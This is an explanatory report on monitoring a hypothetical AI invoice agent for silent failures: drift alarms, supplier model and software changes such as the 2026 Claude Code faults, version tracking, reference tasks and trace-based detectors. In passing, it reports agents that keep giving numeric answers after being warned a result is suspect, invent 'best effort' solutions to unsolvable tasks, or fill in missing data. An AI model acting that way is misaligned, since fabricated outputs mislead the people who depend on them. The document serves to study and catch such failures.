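These figures apply to one period chosen in advance. A real alarm checks every gap between invoices. With 600 invoices a day, there are about 600 gaps, each with a small chance of being long. The table shows how often false alarms would occur in the illustration's ten-hour day.

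| Invoices per hour | Alarm after | Probability for one period | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (whole mailbox) | 10 minutes | 0.005% | About one in 37 working days |
| 2 (one large supplier) | 2 hours | 1.8% | About one in 3 working days |
| 2 (one large supplier) | 5 hours | 0.005% | About one in 2,000 working days |

An alarm on the whole mailbox can be both fast and reliable, but for a single supplier the company has to choose between speed and reliability. A two-hour limit produces a false alarm every few days for one supplier, and would produce about 30 a day for 100 suppliers of that size. With a five-hour limit, the company may not learn of a problem until half the working day has passed. For a supplier that bills once a month, the calculation is useless, and a deadline such as "rent invoice by the fifth" works better.

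A failure may also reduce the flow without stopping it. The baseline of 45 to 75 invoices an hour is too narrow for an alarm, since the count would fall outside it by chance about once every two working days. A count below 35 would occur by chance about once in two years. But neither limit would catch a mail rule that diverts only the supplier that sends two invoices an hour, because the total would fall from 60 to 58. The company has to count that supplier's invoices separately and accept that it will take longer to detect a failure.

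### Weekends and month-ends

Invoices arrive faster at some times than others. Almost none are expected at the weekend, so an alarm tuned to Tuesday morning's rate would go off every Friday evening. The formula still works if m is the number expected for the period being checked. If only six invoices an hour arrive early in the morning, m is 1 for a ten-minute period, and the probability that none arrive in that time is e^−1, or 37%.

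High volume at month-end can instead hide a fault. If invoices arrive at twice the usual 60 an hour, a fault that loses half of them leaves 60 an hour, which looks normal against the everyday baseline.

Invoices also don't arrive independently, because many suppliers send theirs in batches from their own billing software. If the 60 invoices an hour came in six batches of ten, the company would expect only one batch in ten minutes, and the probability of receiving none in that time would again be 37% instead of 0.005%. The simple model can therefore understate this probability by a factor of several thousand.

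The usual solution is to set a separate baseline for each hour of the week and keep a calendar of public holidays and month-ends. This takes time to build because a year has only twelve month-ends, so at first somebody will have to set the month-end limits by judgement. The company could also email itself a test invoice every ten minutes and raise an alarm if one fails to reach the mailbox. Each test invoice has a deadline, so this check also works at night and at weekends. But the agent must be set up to ignore the test invoices, and they won't reveal a rule that affects only one supplier.

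### Format rules for forms and queries

Format rules work well for files, but suppliers' invoices have no agreed format. The company can still store the layout of each supplier's last invoice and send the first invoice with a new layout to the clerk. In the earlier example of the redesigned invoice, this would catch the misread total before the first wrong payment. The clerk would have to check one invoice by hand for each redesign, and most redesigns will turn out to be harmless.

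Answers from other services are harder to check because a wrong answer can be correctly formatted. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which measured silent failures in 15 real APIs, checks that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the total. If the service that Ye and Dang tested ignored the size filter in both queries, each would return 160,884 records, and the sum would be twice the true total. The check might miss the misspelt job title, because no record matches "vice_president", so all of them count as not matching and the sum is correct. A list of permitted values would catch the misspelling.

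Such a check helps only if the agent can act on it. Agents in the same study still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time after being warned that a result was suspect. They tended to give a number anyway. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the error rate to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from 0 to 59%. The instruction had no effect when the agent had no evidence of a problem.

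The other experiments support the same conclusion. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which helped when a tool reported an error but not when it returned incomplete data. In Kraishan's trials, telling agents to check each result did not change how often they noticed a fault. Such instructions are easy to add, but they do little unless a separate check shows the agent what is wrong. The hypothetical invoice agent can already pass doubtful cases to the clerk, which is better than guessing.

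### When the mix of values shifts

Inputs can also drift, meaning that the typical mix of values changes over time. A company might start to receive more invoices in foreign currencies, or larger ones. Data teams often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares today's share in each bin, p, with the share in the baseline, q:

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

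The index is zero if nothing has changed, and a common alarm threshold is 0.2. Suppose the company sorts invoice amounts into ten bins that each held 10% of past invoices. If the share in the top bin doubles to 20% and the others shrink equally, the index is only about 0.08. If the share triples, the index reaches about 0.27 and sets off the alarm.

With few records, chance alone can raise the index. If 50 invoices are sorted into ten bins, each bin holds five on average, but a bin will often hold three or eight. By a standard approximation, this noise produces an average index of 9/50, or 0.18, even without drift. With 200 invoices, the average is 0.045.

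In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated the problem by drawing daily samples for 30 days from data that did not change. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records, it raised one on about 12 days, and with 200, on fewer than two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every sample size.

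The PSI result agrees with the arithmetic, but the study's other results should be treated with caution. The study has one author and uses one dataset, on personal incomes. Singh also claims that the Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold that allows for multiple tests, greatly reduced false alarms, yet the detailed results for sample sizes up to 200 are identical with and without it.

At 600 invoices a day, the company in the illustration could run the PSI once a day on all its invoices. An hourly test on 60 invoices would mostly measure noise, as would a daily test on one supplier's 20. But if the daily test runs in the evening, that day's payments may already have gone out.

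Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company tests 20 fields a day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one on 64% of days, assuming the tests are independent. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described getting so many false alarms that people grew tired of them and silenced them, at the risk of missing real problems.

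A correct drift alarm may not indicate a failure, since holiday labels and month-end invoices are real changes that the business expects. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) dealt with this by testing data checks on two machine-learning systems at Instagram against the performance drops that engineers had said they wanted to hear about. For the invoice agent, this would mean testing only a few fields that affect payments, such as currency and tax rate.

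### How old the reference data is

For reference data, Thoughtworks recommends a written rule that a program can test. In the health-insurance case, the rule would require the grouping of diagnosis codes to match the current version approved by the US agency that runs Medicare. It would also forbid missing or retired codes and name the clinical data team as responsible. If the test failed, the system would block the affected data and notify that team.

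A file's date is a poor guide to the age of its data, because a nightly job can copy the same old table and give it a new date. It is safer to compare the version or "valid from" date inside the table with the publisher's current version. The acceptable age also depends on the kind of data. An exchange rate from last week is out of date, while a tax rate from three years ago may still be correct.

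Blocking makes sense for a report that can wait. In the invoice illustration, an outdated exchange-rate table would justify holding the foreign invoices and letting the others through. If a tenth of all invoices were foreign, there would be 60 a day, probably too many for the clerk to process by hand. The company would do better to hold them until somebody updates the table, which only works if the alarm reaches the person who can do that.

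## How can an organisation tell that the model or software beneath its agent has changed?

An agent may handle an invoice differently from last week even though the layout is the same, and checks on incoming data won't catch this. It can happen when nobody at the company has changed anything, because most parts of an agent belong to suppliers. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, the assistant occasionally ignores this instruction. No error appears, and by the time anyone sees a pattern in the satisfaction scores, the problem is weeks old.

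### Parts that suppliers can change

The table lists the parts beneath the agent in the invoice illustration that could change without any action by the company.

| Part | Possible change | What the company can record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A product name starts to refer to a newer model | Exact model version |
| Default settings | The model reasons for less time before it acts | The setting, if the company chooses it explicitly |
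| Supplier's system prompt (standing instructions to the model) | A new rule to keep answers short | The text if visible, otherwise the product version |
| Software around the model | A new rule about what the agent remembers between steps | Release number |
| Tool interfaces | The ledger renames a field | A copy of the tool descriptions |
| Search index over past invoices | A supplier rebuilds it with different software | Version and build date |
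| Provider's servers | Requests go to different hardware | Usually only the time and the cloud platform |

These parts also depend on each other in undocumented ways. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a search index, which works properly only with the model that converted its documents into numbers. If an operator updates that model but keeps the old index, searches return less relevant documents without showing an error.

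### Why a fixed model version is not enough

The obvious precaution is to request a fixed version of the model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same for as long as a model ID exists. Some older models also have a short name that refers to the latest dated version, so an organisation that uses the short name can receive a different model without asking for one.

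Anthropic can change the software that routes requests, the safety filters and the code that selects each word without changing the model's ID. It says such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. Every ID also has its own retirement schedule, so an organisation using the model will eventually have to switch to another.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. They asked for one token (a short piece of text) in reply and the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages from one 24-hour period with those from the next. Over more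 than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked.

The researchers suspected these changes but could not confirm them. Of the four providers they contacted, two didn't reply and two said they could not share details. A deployer therefore can't rely on its provider to announce a change, even if the provider has a duty to do so.

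The method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at one OpenAI model's prices, compared with $332 for an hourly test of 100 mathematics questions. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change makes the agent worse at reading invoices, and a test of the bare model won't detect changes in the software around it.

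The software beneath an agent can change very often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-source coding agents that published between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Most such tools update themselves or prompt users to update. With the model held fixed, 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, each attempted the same 50 programming tasks twice. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no clear trend. Average token use per task rose by more than 70% between the first nine releases and the latest ones.

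Chance could explain much of the range in success across releases. Two runs of the same release agreed on only 87.7% of tasks. With that much randomness, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about ten points, compared with the 16 points that Ben Sghaier and colleagues observed. Some of the variation is probably real, but they go too far in ruling out chance as an explanation.

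### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a supplier changing what lies beneath an agent. It explains why users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had complained for weeks that the agent had got worse. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

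| Start | Change | Models affected | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April |
| 26 March | Agent repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
| 16 April | New instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the model's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default after users said they would rather have better results by default.

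**Lost reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning, so that the model has access to the reasons for its earlier steps. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools.

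The third change was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline.

Testing failed to stop each fault for a different reason. Anthropic's evaluations had shown the small loss from lower effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of which hid it in most sessions, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to write less passed because the evaluations were too narrow. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader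 set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic credits users who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

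This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the number of users affected or measure the harm from the first two changes. But it shows that an unchanged model can perform worse when the product around it changes. An organisation that had built its agent with Anthropic's kit could have used the same model ID throughout and still had all three problems.

Such an organisation might also have had fewer complaints to alert it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who warns that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

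### Could resource use have given an early warning?

During the same weeks, some users reported reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic believes this was a side effect of the lost reasoning. To save work, its servers keep a processed copy of a conversation and reuse it at the next turn. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the servers couldn't reuse the copy and had to process more of the text again.

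A deployer that tracked how much of its text the provider reused could therefore have seen the fault in the first affected session, without judging the quality of any answer. Anthropic doesn't say when the reports about usage limits began or how large the increase was, so it is unclear how many days sooner the fault would have been found. If only a few sessions had been idle for an hour, the change would have been hard to see in an average over all sessions. The fault wouldn't have affected the invoice agent if it starts a new session for each invoice.

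The other two changes would probably have reduced resource use. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting increased its actions per task from 24.2 to 43.4, with the model and surrounding software unchanged. Claude Code's reduction from high to medium effort was a smaller step, but its effect on resource use may still have been noticeable. An alarm on resource use should therefore respond to falls as well as rises, even though a fall can look like an improvement.

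Such a signal needs few cases, and nobody has to grade them. Suppose the number of tokens per invoice in the illustration has a standard deviation of 40% of its average. The company could then detect a 10% shift in the average by comparing about 250 invoices from before the change with 250 from after it. It receives 250 invoices in just over four hours.

However, a shift in resource use doesn't show that the work has got worse. In the Qwen Code experiment, token use rose by more than 70% without a clear change in success. Totals are even less informative than averages per task. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026), a heavy user of Claude Code, reported that requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, although the number of instructions the user typed barely changed. The user blamed much of this on the agent's decline,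 but had also begun to run many more sessions at once.

That analysis, which Claude itself wrote from the user's logs, linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that the update changed only the display, not the reasoning. Logs can help date a change, but many other things may have changed on the same date.

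### When the fault is on the provider's servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which Anthropic published seven months before the April report, explains an earlier series of faults. The faults were on Anthropic's servers, so they also affected customers who called the models directly and always requested the same version.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

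The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third began around the same time and was an error in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips. The error sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic fixed or reversed the faults on various dates in September. Its evaluations had missed them, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations for privacy reasons. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not at first connect them with that day's routine change.

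The effects depended on which platform customers used to reach the model. On Amazon's cloud platform, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4, and the other two faults did not occur there. A deployer should therefore record the platform as well as the model.

After these faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. These measures did not prevent the problems that arose the following spring in the product's own software and settings.

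### How much complaints can prove

User reports were important in both cases, but people also complain about models that haven't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and included only models with fixed versions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of models. Individual voters also became stricter, probably because they had got used to better models.

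This result matters for a company that has staff rate the agent's reports or emails each month, because the scores may fall when only the raters have changed. To check for this, the company can mix in old outputs that the raters have scored before. If the old outputs also score lower than they did the first time, the raters' standard has probably changed. The problem is smaller for invoices, where the amount due is either right or wrong.

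Sometimes an investigation of complaints finds no main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of reports that its coding agent, Codex, had deteriorated. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as customers and matched user reports to the hardware that had handled each request. It found several small problems, such as slightly worse results on some older machines and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

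At least one fault remained. According to the developer John Zachary Fitch, a Codex release of 1 October 2025 had stopped passing on a setting that tells other programs where to find shared code. Those programs often became very slow instead of failing with a clear error. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. By Fitch's account, the fault lasted about 100 days.

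### Recording the version of every component

To trace such a fault, a company has to know which components the agent used for each task. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse over two weeks, during which its search index, a safety filter and its instructions all change. Without a record of the versions behind each answer, the team can't tell which change is responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend attaching the version of every component to every response, and keeping a single file that lists a combination of versions known to work together.

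In the invoice illustration, the company would store the items from the right-hand column of the first table with each invoice. If misread amounts became more common on Tuesday, and the records showed that only the text-recognition software had been updated on Monday evening, the company would investigate that update first. If two parts had changed together, *AI Assurance* recommends testing each change on its own and then both together.

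The records take up little space, but somebody has to set them up for each component, and they can't include changes that a supplier hides. The company can avoid some surprises by switching off automatic updates and choosing settings explicitly. A team that had set effort to high in Claude Code would not have depended on the default that Anthropic lowered in March.

### Reference tasks and small declines

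A version record shows that something changed, but not whether the agent got worse. To check that, the company needs to regularly rerun reference tasks, which are fixed tasks with known correct results. In the illustration, these could be old invoices for which the clerk has confirmed the supplier, the amounts and the order number. A program can grade the results, so most of the effort goes into preparing the tasks.

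Without reference tasks, the company has to grade samples of real work before and after a suspected change. Small declines then require a great deal of grading. If the success rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of graded tasks needed in each period is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. For a fall from 80% to 77%, n is about 2,940, so the company needs roughly 3,000 graded tasks in each period. A clerk who checked 50 invoices a day would need 60 working days per period. With a better agent, the company needs a smaller sample to detect the same drop, about 1,060 invoices per period for a fall from 95% to 92%. To detect a fall from 95% to only 94%, it would need about 8,200 per period, or all its invoices for nearly 14 days.

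Much of this effort goes into averaging out the differences between easy and hard invoices. If the old and new versions process the same invoices, those differences largely cancel out, and only the invoices whose result changes matter. Suppose 4% get worse and 1% improve, which is again a net loss of three points:

n = 7.85 × (0.05 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 430

About 430 cases are then enough, but this assumes that results rarely change by chance. In the Qwen Code experiment, 12.3% of tasks had a different result when the team ran the same release again. With that much disagreement, detecting the same net loss would require about 1,070 cases. Reading invoices is probably more repeatable than repairing software, and the company can check by running its reference tasks twice before anything changes. If the results vary a lot, it can run each task several times and use the average.

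A small set of reference tasks can miss a real change. With 50 tasks, a standard test would miss a ten-point fall about 60% of the time, even if no task improved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which deals with changes in how models tend to behave, recommends reporting how large a change could still be present when a test finds none. In its experiments, a single overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few areas. The company should likewise check foreign invoices and credit notes separately, although each group needs enough cases.

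### Introducing a new version gradually

When the company controls an update, it can first give the new version a tenth of the invoices. In the illustration, that is 60 a day, so a version that misread every amount would affect 60 invoices on the first day instead of 600. Gradual rollout limits the damage from serious faults but is slow to reveal small ones, because the new version would take 50 working days to process 3,000 invoices.

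The organisation could learn more by letting both versions process the same invoices while only the old one can queue payments. A program compares their results, and the clerk reads only the invoices on which they differ. If the results differ on 5% of 430 invoices, the clerk reads about 22. When the two versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those invoices don't affect the comparison of their accuracy.

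Running two versions at once costs roughly twice as much and requires access to the old version, which the supplier may have withdrawn. The company should therefore store the results of its reference tasks so that it can still compare a new version with one that is no longer available.

### What reference tasks miss

Reference tasks measure the agent only on the work they contain. If the company chose its invoices in January and a large supplier has since begun to send handwritten credit notes, an update could make the agent much worse at reading those notes without affecting the score. The company can reduce this risk by adding recent examples every month, including some that the agent got wrong. It should keep the older ones too, because a score on a completely new set isn't comparable with last month's.

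Test conditions can also differ from those of real work. A short test in a new session would not have triggered the bug that affected Claude Code after an hour's pause. Because the reference invoices must not trigger real payments, organisations usually run them against a copy of the ledger, so the tests miss faults in the connection to the real ledger.

Even a realistic test can miss a rare fault. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a run of 100 reference tasks with one request each would have had a 45% chance of sending none to the wrong servers. A company processing 600 invoices a day with one request each would have sent about five a day to those servers. The agent usually makes several requests per invoice, so the number of invoices affected would probably have been higher.

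## What do the agent's steps and tool calls reveal?

Reference tasks cover a fixed set of old invoices, but the agent in the illustration also leaves a trace for every new invoice it handles. A trace is a record of the agent's steps in one task, including its model calls, tool calls and their results. A program can check a trace without knowing the correct answer, within seconds of the agent finishing and well before the day's payments go out.

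*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only in the trace, the record of an agent's steps and tool calls. For example, an agent may misunderstand an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until it gets stuck in a loop much later. The article sets out a research programme and doesn't measure how many failures can be found in traces. It also explains that reading traces by hand is impractical because coding agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue, and the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

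### The trace of one invoice

Processing an invoice takes far fewer steps. The table shows an invented trace from the illustration, leaving out the model calls between the tool calls.

| Time | Operation | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:00 | Agent starts | Agent version, model requested |
| 10:42:02 | Tool call: fetch the email | Success |
| 10:42:05 | Tool call: extract the data | Success |
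| 10:42:09 | Tool call: look up the purchase order | Error: time-out |
| 10:42:21 | Tool call: look up the purchase order | Success |
| 10:42:25 | Tool call: queue the payment | Success |
| 10:42:28 | Tool call: post to the ledger | Success |
| 10:42:31 | Last model call | Model that answered, tokens used, reason for stopping |

Engineers call each such operation a span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, is developing a standard vocabulary for the spans of AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the type of operation, the agent's version, the model requested and the model that answered, the type of any error, and the reason the model stopped. Another field records how many input tokens the provider reused from earlier text, a number that could have revealed the lost reasoning in Claude Code.

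Traces include the text of instructions and messages only if the organisation switches this on. Without that text, the company in the illustration may be able to see that the agent called the model before queueing a payment, but not what amount the model had read. But recording it makes the trace store another collection of suppliers' bank details to protect. Even a full trace doesn't expose the model's private reasoning, as Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, on the website of the software vendor TrueFoundry.

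The standard is unfinished. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions to their own repository, and by 21 August they had no official release and still carried the status "Development", according to Wang. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes to the conventions in each of five successive versions, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. After such an update, an alarm that filters on the old name would match nothing and so never fire. To reduce this risk, OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep the old version as the default.

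What a company can record also depends on the agent it buys. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that some agent frameworks record traces themselves while others rely on separate tools. Before buying an agent, the company should therefore ask the vendor for a sample trace and check that the trace covers every tool that can move money.

### Six signals and their harmless causes

Every signal in a trace has innocent explanations as well as worrying ones. The table gives an example of each for the invoice illustration.

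| Signal | Possible failure | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | The agent can't find an order and keeps searching | One invoice covers several orders |
| Skipped step | The agent queues a payment without looking up the order | Rent has no purchase order |
| Unusual order | The agent looks up the order after queueing the payment | The clocks of two systems disagree |
| Tool error, then a confident result | The agent invents the missing data | The agent found the data with another tool |
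| Early stop | The agent never posts the invoice | The agent recognised a duplicate |
| Jump in cost or length | The agent is confused, or an update has changed it | The invoice has 20 pages |

**Skipped steps** are the easiest of these to check in a routine workflow, because the company knows which steps each invoice needs. A few lines of ordinary code can raise an alarm whenever the agent queues a payment without a successful order lookup, unless the supplier is on a list of those that don't need one. The same rule could also block the payment before it enters the queue. Huo and colleagues observe that developers look at traces when something has gone wrong but rarely turn what they learn into automatic checks, so many teams could probably add such rules with little work.

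The limit on **repeated calls** should depend on the tool. Five searches for the same order waste a little money, but two calls to the payment software may pay a supplier twice. Time-outs make double payment more likely, because an agent that gets no reply can't tell whether its first call went through and may try again. The company could allow several searches per invoice but investigate any second payment call for the same invoice.

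An alarm for every **tool error** would be a nuisance, because some errors, like the time-out in the invented trace, do no harm. An error matters if the agent then acts without getting the information another way. Naagarajan and Streif tested several signals on a customer-service agent, and identified errors by searching tool results for words such as "not found", "invalid" and "denied". In one set of runs, the error rate was 44% for airline tasks and 72% for retail tasks, so an error was weak evidence that a particular run had failed.

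When an agent **stops early**, the recorded stop reason only sometimes helps explain why. The value "length" means the model reached its limit and may have broken off mid-answer. The value "stop" means the model ended its answer normally, which can happen whether the agent finished the job or gave up.

Stopping can also be the right thing to do. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on production tasks, includes procurement problems that have no solution because their constraints conflict. In most responses, the agent made up a "best effort" solution instead of saying that none existed. In the invoice illustration, an agent that should have passed a case to the clerk but carried on would leave a complete trace, so an alarm for early stopping would not fire.

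The **cost and length** of a run need a separate baseline for each kind of invoice. With a single average, every 20-page invoice would look suspicious, while a two-page invoice that took three times as many steps as it should might not.

### How well do these signals detect failures?

The most careful test so far is by Naagarajan and Streif. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers, for instance by changing a reservation. A run counts as successful only if the database ends up in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. Their main corpus has 660 runs by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only 64 of those runs succeeded.

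Their method needs no examples of failure. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text, and works as follows:

1. Record the activations just before each step the agent takes.
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over the steps of successful runs.
3. For each step of a new run, measure how far its activations h lie from normal: z = √(average of ((h − μ)/σ)² over all activations).
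4. Give the run the score of its most unusual step.
5. Raise an alarm if the score is higher than those of, say, 90% of successful runs.

Naagarajan and Streif judged the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. They also used AUROC to judge simple rules that ignore what the agent wrote, such as counting its steps.

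| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated calls and similar text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Unusual order of tools | 0.619 | – | – |
| Difference from the text of successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The activations did best, with a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.857. They beat transcript length, the comparison Naagarajan and Streif had chosen in advance, by 0.147. The number of steps was a stronger baseline, and the activations beat it by only 0.071. Most of that advantage comes from the retail tasks, because on the airline tasks the two were nearly equal (0.783 for activations against 0.769 for steps).

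Failing agents took longer than successful ones on airline tasks but were slightly quicker on retail tasks. An alarm for long runs would therefore have been useful on the airline tasks but slightly worse than chance on the retail tasks.

The two rows on repetition and unusual order test ideas from other researchers. George and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector that looks for cycles: identical tool calls, recurring transitions between the same tools, and steps with similar text. The other detector, from He and colleagues (2025), records which tool normally follows which and flags departures. Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt both from the descriptions, so the originals might do better. In this test, both scored lower than a plain count of steps. Only 27.2% of the failed runs contained any repeated calls or transitions, so an alarm based on them would have missed nearly three quarters of the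 failures.

Most companies can't use the best detector in the table because it needs the model's activations, which commercial APIs generally don't provide. The remaining signals are weaker. A model judge that read the transcripts did no better than chance. Comparing the text with that of successful runs gave unstable results. In a smaller set of runs, this method's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer.

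The results also depend on how obvious the failures are. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only runs without a tool error, the activations scored 0.624, not far above chance. Their agent failed about 90% of its tasks, which is too many for an invoice agent in practical use, and a stronger agent may fail in other ways.

### Why simple rules do so well

Most of the failures in this corpus are omissions, in which the agent stops before the job is done while the goal is still reachable. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and tested after every step whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Some step made that impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The rest contain no harmful action to detect and look like ordinary work that ends too soon, so a detector that reads the full text of a run may have little more useful information than one that only counts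 the steps.

The effect is even stronger for tools meant to identify the step where a run went wrong. An omission has no such step, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. On the retail tasks in a smaller corpus, a rule that always names the last step was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the method based on activations. When Naagarajan and Streif counted only failures with a step that replay could confirm, the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

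Some published systems do better than guessing from a step's position alone. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, a system called RAFFLES identifies the correct step in 51.6% of one set of cases, compared with 15.9% for always choosing the first step. But on another set, the best result in the benchmark's original paper was 8.6%, below the 12.1% for always choosing the last step. A company offered a trace monitor should therefore ask how well a count of steps, or a rule that always chooses the last step, does on the same runs.

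The tasks in τ-bench differ from customer to customer, so the researchers had no fixed list of steps to check against. The company in the illustration has an easier job because every invoice should end with a ledger entry or a message to the clerk. A rule that flags any invoice with neither would catch an agent that gives up quietly, without using statistics. Statistical detectors are more useful for invoices on which the agent completes every required step but behaves oddly along the way.

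### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the hypothetical agent mishandles 1% of its 600 daily invoices, and a monitor flags 90% of the mishandled invoices (its recall) and 5% of the correctly handled ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Handled correctly | 29.7 | 564.3 | 594 |
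| Total | 35.1 | 564.9 | 600 |

The clerk gets about 35 alarms a day, of which about 5 are real and 30 are false, so the precision is 5.4/35.1, or about 15%. Precision is this low even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because that rate applies to the 594 correct invoices, and 5% of 594 is much more than 90% of the six incorrect ones.

In general, if a share π of invoices is mishandled:

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

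Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would be only 17% even at 100% recall. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 48%, with about 11 alarms a day.

A recall of 90% is also optimistic. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that combined the activations with tool errors and the text of the transcript. It caught 57.6% of failures when the threshold was set to flag 5% of successful runs. At a failure rate of 1%, they calculate a precision of 10%, which falls to 6% if the threshold flags 10% of successful runs. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review.

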